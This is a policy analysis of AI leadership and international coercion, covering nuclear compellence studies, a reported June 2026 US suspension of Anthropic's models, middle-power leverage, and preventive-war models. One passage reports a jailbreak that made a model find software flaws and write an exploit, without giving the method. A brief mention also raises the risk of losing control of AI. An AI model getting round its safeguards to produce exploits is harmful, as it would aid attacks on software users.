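Strong states may still get their way more often than a list of threats suggests. A weak government that expects to lose may give in before anyone threatens it openly, so its case never appears on the list. The list would then overrepresent governments that are willing to resist.

### The record of nuclear threats

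In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to test whether nuclear weapons make compellent threats more likely to succeed. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear group is too small to show that the weapons make threats less effective, but the results give no sign that they help.

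They argue that a compellent threat works best if the challenger could simply take what it wants, or if it could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet both conditions poorly, because they destroy territory instead of capturing it, and a state that used them over a minor dispute would face an enormous political backlash.

Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, also from 2013. He looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The side with more warheads won about 54 percent of the time, and the side with fewer about 15 percent. In the auction Fearon describes, a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can bid more risk. But Kroenig's 52 observations are 26 pairs of states, each counted from both sides, and some pairs belong to the same crisis, so they provide less evidence than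 52 independent cases would.

Both findings can be true because the studies address different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether nuclear weapons help a state change another's behaviour. Kroenig asks which side wins once two nuclear powers are in a crisis, and the winner may only have been defending what it had. It is also hard to tell what decided a particular crisis. In 1962 the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. But the US Navy also dominated the surrounding waters, and Washington secretly promised to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

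Neither dataset includes a lead in AI, so the reasoning applies to AI better than the percentages do. AI could be a better tool of compellence than nuclear weapons because an AI-equipped army might be able to seize what its government wants, and a cyber attack might have few bad consequences for the attacker. But a cyber attack would usually do far less harm than a nuclear one, so the target might prefer to endure it rather than give in.

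### What the atomic monopoly obtained

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. That monopoly is the closest historical case to a large lead in a decisive technology, but it produced few concessions in peacetime. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. President Truman later claimed that he had forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

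The Berlin blockade is the hardest case to interpret. In 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin, and the United States sent B-29s to Britain. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones sent to Britain could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted almost another ten months, so the threat did not quickly compel Moscow to end it. But Soviet forces never shot down the aircraft supplying the city, and fear of the bomb may be one reason. That fear may also have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, though the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and might not have invaded anyway.

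The U.S. nuclear monopoly also had military limits. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and around 50 two years later, while the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe. The historian David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin became more stubborn because he feared that compromise would look like weakness. This fits Sechser's theory that targets resist partly to discourage further demands.

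The United States also withheld atomic secrets from Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped build the bomb. A 1946 US law ended most of the cooperation. Within months Britain decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The United States agreed to share again in 1958. Withholding the secrets delayed Britain's bomb but also gave Britain a reason to stop depending on American goodwill.

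The comparison between atomic weapons and AI is imperfect in several ways. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, points out that an atomic test is much easier to detect than a breakthrough in AI. Paper filters on British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, yet some senior US officials refused to believe the result until they saw more evidence. There is no comparable way to detect superintelligence, so a leading country might threaten a rival that doesn't know it has fallen behind, or that wrongly thinks it has caught up.

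The bomb's power was obvious after Hiroshima, whereas AI may take years to spread through an economy or an army. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while China is only months behind the United States in AI. A leader with so little time would have to make its demands quickly, and its target could often stall.

A much bigger difference from the atomic bomb is that the companies that own AI models sell access to them around the world. The United States did not sell other countries access to its atomic bombs, so Truman could not threaten to withdraw it. A country that leads in AI can harm countries that depend on its companies' models by cutting off their access, without attacking anything.

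### Eighteen days in June 2026

The United States showed how quickly this could happen. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic extends Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners |
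| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both new models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government clears some US organisations for Mythos 5. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group, at the government's request |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both Anthropic models, and access starts to return the next day |

The first partner countries were all friendly to the United States. They included Canada, France, Germany, Japan and India, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which cites a Financial Times report. Organisations in these countries had been promised Mythos Preview, but the order of 12 June covered only the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other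 models were unaffected.

The order still cut off almost everyone, including American customers. It applied even to foreigners inside the United States, such as Anthropic's foreign employees, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. **A government that can't withhold a model selectively has to cut off its own citizens along with its target.** Better identity checks would let it use the same power with less harm to its own citizens.

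Overseas partners waited longer for Mythos 5 than American partners did. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie, 2026) reports that the limits on GPT-5.6 also ended later.

### What Washington wanted

The stated reason was national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile actors could *jailbreak* the models (get round their safeguards). Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, and in one case it produced code that exploited a flaw. The Council on Foreign Relations gives another reported reason, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models.

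Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and all the models it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the exploit. If Anthropic is right, cutting off Fable 5 didn't deny anyone this particular ability. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that finding, and the government didn't publish its own evidence.

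Some observers saw a vendetta against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk in March. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his case for a proper review agency doesn't depend on it. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that a vendetta wasn't the only motive, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon.

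Whether this was coercion depends on whom one takes to be the target. Coercion requires a demand, and there is no public sign that Washington demanded anything from Canada, France or Japan in return for access. Towards allies, this looks like security policy with a large side effect. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* gives a clearer example of coercion, reporting that the United States had earlier used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

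The episode looks much more like compellence of Anthropic. Bove cites a Politico report that the company had resisted official requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. After the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government early access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. The filter addressed the stated concern, as a repair does after a product recall. The promises went beyond that concern, though Anthropic says some build on work it was already doing.

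The government only had to ask OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Winter-Levy and his co-authors say the government "barred" the public release, while OpenAI says it agreed to a temporary limit and doesn't want such limits to become normal. The difference may have been small in practice, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, and one visible use of power can make later threats unnecessary.

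It is unclear whether the law allows this. Rasser explains that the government relied on export rules, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. If courts reject the export argument, a future government would need a new law or the companies' cooperation to make the same threat believable.

### How allies responded

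Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify. He linked the order to Canada's plan to double its exports to countries other than the United States (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

France tried to bargain for access to Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes how President Macron used the G7 summit of rich democracies to explore access through "trusted partners". He had also held a call with China's leader before the summit. One analyst in *Making China the elephant in the room* (Osmonbekov, 2026) interprets the call as an attempt to show Washington that France had other options. But Europe already depends on China for minerals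 used in chips and clean energy, so turning from the US to China for AI would make it more dependent on China.

The European push for independence predates the June order. The European Union had launched a plan for "tech sovereignty" earlier that month, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Gulf investment funds had also put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026). The order gave supporters of such plans a vivid example, but it is too early to say how much extra investment it prompted.

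These responses show how carrying out a threat to withhold access can weaken later threats. A country that has never lost access may see little reason to pay for a substitute. Once it has lost access, even for 18 days, it may build one, and the next threat has less force. A leader therefore has a reason to avoid cutting off access, but if it never does, others may doubt that it would.

### What access is worth

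The force of a threat to cut off access depends on the best substitute. Suppose the best model is worth $10 billion a year to a country, the best alternative is worth $8 billion, and switching would cost $1 billion once. Losing access would then cost the country $3 billion in the first year and $2 billion a year afterwards. On cost alone, it should refuse any demand that would cost it more.

The harm could be much greater if the cut-off came without warning, for instance while a hospital system or a power company was using the model to repair a dangerous flaw. A downloaded open-weight model offers some protection, because no government can switch it off remotely. But most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a country that relies on them may still lose access to later versions.

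Winter-Levy and his co-authors use a similar idea to plan for *middle powers*, countries such as Canada, Japan and France that have influence but can't match the United States or China. They call the gap between the best models and the cheap or open alternatives the *frontier premium*. Combining it with the speed of progress gives four possible worlds. Fast progress and a large premium produce Chokepoint World, and the names of the other three suggest this arrangement:

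| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slower progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Faster progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies build systems that others can't copy. They find ways to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the means and a motive to keep the best systems at home. Allies may lobby for access for their government agencies, but the public would get only weaker models.

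If progress is slower but the best models have a large advantage over those otherwise available, access to them would still be valuable, but a country would have more time to negotiate for it or build alternatives. If the advantage is small, withholding access gives little leverage, and it matters more who uses the available models well. Fast progress would then make using them well urgent, because rivals and criminals would also keep getting better models cheaply.

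Winter-Levy and his co-authors acknowledge that the two variables are connected, because heavy spending on computing may both speed up progress and help the leader. Faster progress also makes the same lag worth more to the leader, which pushes the premium up unless the followers shorten their lag.

### Chokepoints and counter-leverage

A *chokepoint* is a part of a supply chain that others can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of their specialised memory. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think leverage from chokepoints is useful in almost every scenario, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that countries become indispensable in one part of the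 chain instead of competing in all of it.

*Digital swing states*, in the Hindustan Times, argues that a group of middle powers could instead answer American restrictions by moving to open-weight models or European chip designs. A threat to switch is most believable when those alternatives are nearly as good, but then the countries have little to fear from losing American models. In Chokepoint World, where they would need leverage most, switching would hurt them badly and Washington would know it. A threat to stop supplying chip-making machines doesn't have this weakness.

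European governments could threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, but this would take effect more slowly than cutting off access to an AI model, which can be done in an evening. Chip factories already own the machines they need, so stopping new deliveries would mostly limit future production. Withdrawing spare parts and engineers would work faster. ASML also depends on American components, including a light source from its subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the same supply chain. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls Dutch or European controls on ASML's machines an appealing "desperation move" that might not serve their economic interests.

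Other options avoid a direct threat to the United States. Forethought proposes that middle powers help Washington compete with China and secure continued access in return. This works only while the competition is close, because the United States would have less reason to provide access if it no longer needed their help. Middle powers could become less dependent by pooling money to build their own models, but *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* puts the cost for a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years.

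China has shown that a chokepoint can win concessions. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that factories need for magnets, motors and many weapons. Three weeks later it agreed to suspend them for a year, while the United States agreed to cut some tariffs and suspend a rule that extended its technology restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Each side could act quickly and reverse course if the other cheated, which made the deal easier to trust than a promise never to ask for more. The deal also gave American manufacturers a year to look for other suppliers.

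## Protective and beneficial uses of a lead

A government that can withhold a model can also share it, or use it on other countries' behalf. A leading country could use better AI to stop epidemics, check that states keep arms agreements, protect its allies and help poorer countries grow. Each kind of help creates a degree of dependence, but some kinds are much harder to withdraw than others.

### Biodefence

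Early detection matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, a health service that finds an outbreak nine days sooner finds it with one eighth as many people infected. AI could help by spotting unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage or hospital samples. Someone has to collect those samples where the outbreak starts, so a leader that wants to protect itself has to put equipment in countries that may have no AI industry.

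AI can also help to design vaccines, but in the last pandemic trials and production took much longer than design. Moderna settled on its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. US regulators authorised it 11 months later, after it had been tested in people and production had been built up. AI might help more with diseases that have defeated vaccine designers for decades, but this is still unproven.

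One of the better demonstrated results is in preventing the misuse of synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could slip past this software. The team helped write a patch that caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. They worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have been toxic.

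A vaccine has to reach most of the people at risk, wherever they live. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of "powerful AI". COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent, because only about a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose by early 2022. Many of those countries had relied on a manufacturer in India, and India largely stopped vaccine exports for months in 2021 to deal with its own epidemic.

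The leading state can also depend on others. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. A worldwide detection system would need cooperation from governments that expect something in return.

### Monitoring arms agreements

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control, but they offer no evidence. The best evidence comes from a much narrower system. An international network of sensors is used to detect nuclear tests, and its computers have to distinguish real events from background noise. NET-VISA, a statistical program built by Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013), missed about 60 percent fewer events than the software then in use, and it also found some events that human analysts had overlooked.

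That network shares its data with every member state, so a government that distrusts Washington can do its own analysis. If only the leader had the sensors and the software, everyone else would have to take its word. In February 2003 the US secretary of state showed satellite pictures to the United Nations as evidence that Iraq had chemical weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Better monitoring by one side is therefore a weak basis for an agreement unless the other side can check the results.

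The same information can also help an attacker, because a system that counts a rival's mobile launchers has to find them first. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often reject agreements because monitoring strong enough to reveal cheating would also expose them to attack. Delaying the release of the data might help, since an inspector can use a location that is a month old while an attacker needs one that is minutes old. But if the leading state runs the sensors, it still sees the fresh data, so the delay reassures the rival only if someone else controls the sensors.

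### Protecting allies, and why a shield can threaten

A state that leads in AI can search its allies' software for flaws, warn them of attacks and shoot down missiles aimed at them. When Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, American, British, French and Jordanian forces helped stop nearly all of them. This shows that a coalition can protect a partner, but not how much AI would improve that protection.

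In this case the ally needs only the technology's effects, not the technology itself. This suits a leader that wants to keep its secrets, but the leader can end the protection overnight. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week while pressing Kyiv over peace talks.

Protection can also threaten countries outside the alliance. Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear missiles and the leader builds a shield that can stop 20. The shield would be nearly useless against all 200, but if the leader struck first and destroyed 180, it could stop the remaining 20. **A shield too weak to stop a full attack may still make a first strike tempting.** The rival has to plan for a first strike even if the leader built the shield purely for defence, and it would worry more if AI made interceptors cheaper.

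A rival may retaliate against an ally for accepting such protection. When the United States put a missile defence battery in South Korea in 2017, China objected that the radar could reach into its territory, and punished South Korean businesses.

The leader could offer to share the shield with its rival, as Ronald Reagan did with missile defense at the Reykjavik summit in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share milking machines. An offer to share the most valuable technology is hard to believe from a country that restricts ordinary exports, so a leader that blocks chip sales today would have trouble making such an offer credible.

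### Shared science and economic growth

Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He thinks this could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years, but at that rate it would take the full ten years and probably more. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 a person, income would reach roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, against about $13,000 in China. If the 20 percent is growth in the whole economy and the population grows by 2.5 percent a year, the ten-year figure falls to about $9,700.

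He cites the precedent of East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. He admits that he is less confident about growth than about medicine, because intelligence alone cannot solve corruption and weak institutions.

Measured benefits are much smaller. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health covered nearly 40,000 patient visits at Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study did not find a statistically significant improvement in patient outcomes, and OpenAI was testing its own product, but the reduction in errors is still a benefit to clinics in a country that trains no frontier models.

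The clinics got that benefit from an American company's model, and they could lose access to it. A country that learns to make a vaccine, or buys a better seed, can keep using it after relations with the supplier break down. **A leader that can withdraw its help can also use that help to coerce, whatever its motive for giving it.** Open-weight models and local factories reduce this dependence, but they also give the leader less control over misuse.

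Pruet and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that most countries could be excluded. If AI needs far more computing power before it can speed up science, perhaps only the United States and China could afford it. Other countries might then fall so far behind that they became militarily irrelevant, unless international agreements prevented it.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed turning these benefits into a strategy. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. It would use the lead to become militarily superior (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated until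 they too were better off accepting the offer, and would "give up competing with democracies". He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War.

He argues that somebody will probably lead, and that a world led by AI-powered autocracies would be far worse. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace by itself. The bargain could be very good for a poor democracy that only wants medicines and growth.

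Critics say this is still dominance, only on better terms. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". Even *Life Liberty and Superintelligence*, an admiring essay in Arena Magazine, interprets him as describing the possible "long-term hegemony of Western democracies". Amodei also runs a company that would benefit if governments held back its Chinese competitors.

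The charge seems accurate, since the proposal asks rivals to accept permanent inferiority. Whether that makes the proposal wrong depends on what the coalition would do with its position and what would happen without it. In practice, autocrats might refuse even a generous offer. Amodei also wants democracies to provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block, and imagines an AI in everyone's pocket that helps dissidents organise. A ruler who accepted the bargain might therefore contribute to his own overthrow. This is Sechser's problem of the strong challenger again, because accepting the first demand makes the next one harder to resist.

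*The Hopium Wars* (2024), by the physicist Max Tegmark, objects mainly on safety grounds. He argues that if the West races, China will too, both will cut corners, and whoever wins will lose control of the AI. He would rather have every country develop controllable "tool AI" and hold back AGI until its makers can show that it is safe. He also expects the United States and China to end up "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into adopting such standards. A middle power could then face two dominant states instead of one coalition.

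### The Baruch Plan and Atoms for Peace

The United States has twice offered to share a technology in which it led. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license the rest. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how, but only after the system of control was working. No state could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

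The order of the steps was a serious obstacle, because each side's plan asked the other to take the first large risk. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its raw materials at the start, while the United States gave up little until later and could still walk away. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring states to destroy their bombs within three months. It also kept the Security Council veto and left punishment to each country's own laws.

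In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them. Better terms might not have helped. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and that the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko was later certain Stalin would never have given it up. By mid-1946 the US government had lost hope of an agreement, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it was negotiating only for propaganda. They think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail.

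The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an earlier draft of the American plan, proposed to address the problem of dependence by spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that no state would be left helpless if the arrangement collapsed. But having a plant on its territory would also let a country cheat faster. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, while starting from nothing would take several years.

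President Eisenhower asked for much less in his Atoms for Peace proposal of December 1953. The United States offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully, and kept its own weapons.

| | Baruch Plan | Atoms for Peace | Amodei's coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader offers | Know-how and, at the end, its bombs | Reactors, fuel and training | Medicines, growth and other benefits of AI |
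| What it asks for | International control without a veto | Peaceful use, later with inspections | Support, and an end to competition |
| Who would hold the lead | An international authority | The United States | The coalition |

Amodei compares his plan to Atoms for Peace, and the comparison is apt because neither requires the leader to give up its lead. Atoms for Peace provided dozens of countries with research reactors and trained scientists, and led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957 and began inspecting nuclear sites in the early 1960s. The program also spread some of the means to make nuclear weapons. India got the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a reactor that Canada supplied and that used heavy water from the United States.

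Scholars disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian power programmes also make a country easier to monitor and to punish with sanctions.

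AI may be harder to share safely than nuclear technology. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, extra nuclear weapons add little once a state has a secure second-strike capability, while AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau. A leader could therefore keep finding reasons to hold back its best systems. A recipient can also copy an AI model and retrain it for another purpose, whereas a reactor is large and its location is known.

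### Favouring defensive technology

In 2002 Nick Bostrom argued for *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The programmer Vitalik Buterin made a similar case in 2023 under the name "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defence, among other things. The reasoning is that even if nobody can stop a dangerous technology for good, governments and companies can often affect which technology arrives first. If a new way to make pathogens is five years away and a good defence is eight years away, the world is exposed for three years. Bringing the defence forward by three years closes the gap without requiring anyone to give up research.

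A leader also has selfish reasons to invest in protection. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that long-run success depends on the benefit left after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If one country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40, while a slower one gains 80 and loses 10, the slower country comes out ahead, 70 to 60. Jackson's own scenarios are also hypothetical, and nobody has measured these losses for whole countries.

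People often can't tell in advance which technologies are defensive. Experts in 1946 thought they could "denature" nuclear fuel so that it would power reactors but be useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible. Pruet and colleagues give an example that is still unresolved. Higher-temperature superconductors might expose missile submarines, but they would also bring wide benefits. The Microsoft team had to show how to evade DNA screening before it could improve the screening.

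As a rough test, a technology is protective if its owner would be glad for rivals to have it too. Most governments would be happy for a rival to have better disease detection, but not a better missile shield. The answer also depends on who gets the technology and when. An attacker can use a secret vaccine to protect itself from its own biological weapon, but giving everyone the vaccine makes the weapon much less useful. A leading state that wants others to see its biodefence as defensive therefore has to share it before it knows who its enemies will be.

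Baruch accepted that the line between dangerous and harmless activities was "not hard and fast" and wanted the authority to keep revising it. He thought the authority had to lead the world in atomic research to do that well. A body that drew the same line for AI would need access to frontier models and people who understood them, and in late 2026 it would have to get them from the companies and governments it was supposed to judge.

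## Preventive attack and sabotage while the gap is opening

Under Amodei's strategy, autocracies would have to trust that a much stronger coalition of democracies will treat them well. A government that doesn't trust the coalition may try to stop it from becoming that strong. A *preventive attack* is one that a state makes because it expects its relative power to fall. The target may only be training a better model, with no plans for aggression.

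### Why a rising state can't buy peace

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 unit, one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each would suffer 0.1 in damage from the fighting. The stronger state can expect 0.5 from a war and the weaker state 0.3, so both do better with any split that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7.

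Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why governments still end up fighting. The first is that each side hides or exaggerates its strength, so the two disagree about who would win. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes this worse, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its networks. The second reason is the commitment problem, which is that nothing will make the side that is growing stronger keep to terms agreed today. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war this way even if neither side has any secrets.

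A two-period model illustrates the incentive for preventive attack. In each period, a declining state A and a rising state B divide something worth 1. A would win a war in the first period with probability *p*_H, but in the second with only the lower probability *p*_L. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and fighting costs the two sides *c*_A and *c*_B.

1. If A attacks now, it can expect 2*p*_H − *c*_A.
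2. If A waits, the most B can give it in the first period is everything, which is worth 1.
3. In the second period B could expect 1 − *p*_L − *c*_B from a war, so it will never leave A with more than *p*_L + *c*_B.
4. The best A can hope for from peace is therefore 1 + *p*_L + *c*_B.

A attacks if the war is worth more to it than the best possible peace, which means:

2*p*_H − *p*_L − (*c*_A + *c*_B) > 1

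Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.9 now and 0.3 later. If the joint costs of war are 0.3, the left side is 1.2 and war pays. If they are 0.6, it is 0.9 and A prefers peace. In the first case B would gladly promise A a larger share of the second period to avoid the war, but A has no way to hold B to that promise once B is stronger. **B's growth can therefore cause a war that B doesn't want and would pay to avoid.**

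How long the result lasts matters a great deal. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 now and 0.1 in every later period. If there are *n* periods in all, war pays A as long as the joint costs are below *np*_H − (*n* − 1)*p*_L − 1:

| Number of periods | War pays if joint costs are below |
|---|---|
| 2 | War never pays |
| 3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 7.1 |

Over ten periods, a war would be worth fighting unless its losses exceeded three periods' stakes. This is why it matters so much whether an AI lead would be permanent. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage is in effect expecting a very large *n*, while someone who expects followers to keep catching up within months sees much less reason to fight.

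Nuclear weapons greatly increase the expected losses from war. If the two sides would lose 50 periods' stakes in a nuclear war, even a 7 percent chance of one would mean an average loss of 3.5, enough to prevent the ten-period war. At a 6 percent chance, the average loss would be 3.0, and attacking would still be worthwhile if the war caused no other losses. An attacker that thought it could keep the fighting limited might therefore take the risk, and an attack that looked less likely to escalate, such as a cyber attack on a data centre, would be more tempting than an invasion.

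This highly simplified model assumes that a war settles everything and that leaders care as much about the distant future as about today. In the table's example, a president who thinks only two periods ahead would never attack. But the model also assumes that B hands over everything in the first period, which a rising power is unlikely to do in practice. A smaller offer would make war more attractive to A.

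### Three decisions about a rising rival

Before the First World War, some German commanders expected Russia's rearmament to make it unbeatable by about 1917. In 1914 the chief of the general staff favoured fighting while Germany could still win. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war, but the reasoning is the same as state A's.

Fifty years later, the United States made the opposite choice. The Kennedy administration considered stopping China's nuclear programme by force and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A State Department study that year had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of attacking. In the model's terms, American officials thought *p*_L would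 be nearly as high as *p*_H.

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor because Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. If she is right, the attack delayed Iraq but made its programme harder to find. Attacks on data centres could have the same effect if the victim moved its work underground.

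None of these three targets had nuclear weapons at the time, but the United States and China both have them. American leaders in 1964 also knew what an atomic bomb could do, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless.

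Some analysts don't rule out a preventive attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. An AI race could also push the dispute over Taiwan into war, even if nobody planned an attack over AI, because Taiwan makes most advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

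### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most direct study of the danger. They argue that the pressure on a state to attack depends on how it expects power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable.

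The model above has terms for everything on this list except the last item, because in the model B always uses its strength against A. Rising powers don't always do that. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a fight, partly because few people in London expected the Americans to attack. Whether Beijing fears superior American AI depends on how it expects Washington to use it. An offer of an "eternal 1991" is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government, which saw the Soviet Union collapse that year.

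Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely. But they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

A leader whose rivals are catching up is also a declining state, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war is 0.9 while it has the monopoly and 0.5 once its rival catches up. Over two periods, it gains by attacking if the joint costs of war are below 0.3. The follower in the table faced a drop of the same size, from 0.5 to 0.1, but never gained by attacking over two periods. Over ten periods, the leader gains if the joint costs are below 3.5, and the follower gains if they are below 3.1. **For a shift of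 the same size, the side that is stronger now has more to gain from fighting now.** A monopolist also no longer has to guess whether AGI is possible or what it can do, and it could use the AGI to plan the attack.

A leader four to eight months ahead might have to choose within months between attacking its rival and living with an equal, if it believed the rival was about to reach AGI too. But the closest precedent is reassuring, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its atomic monopoly.

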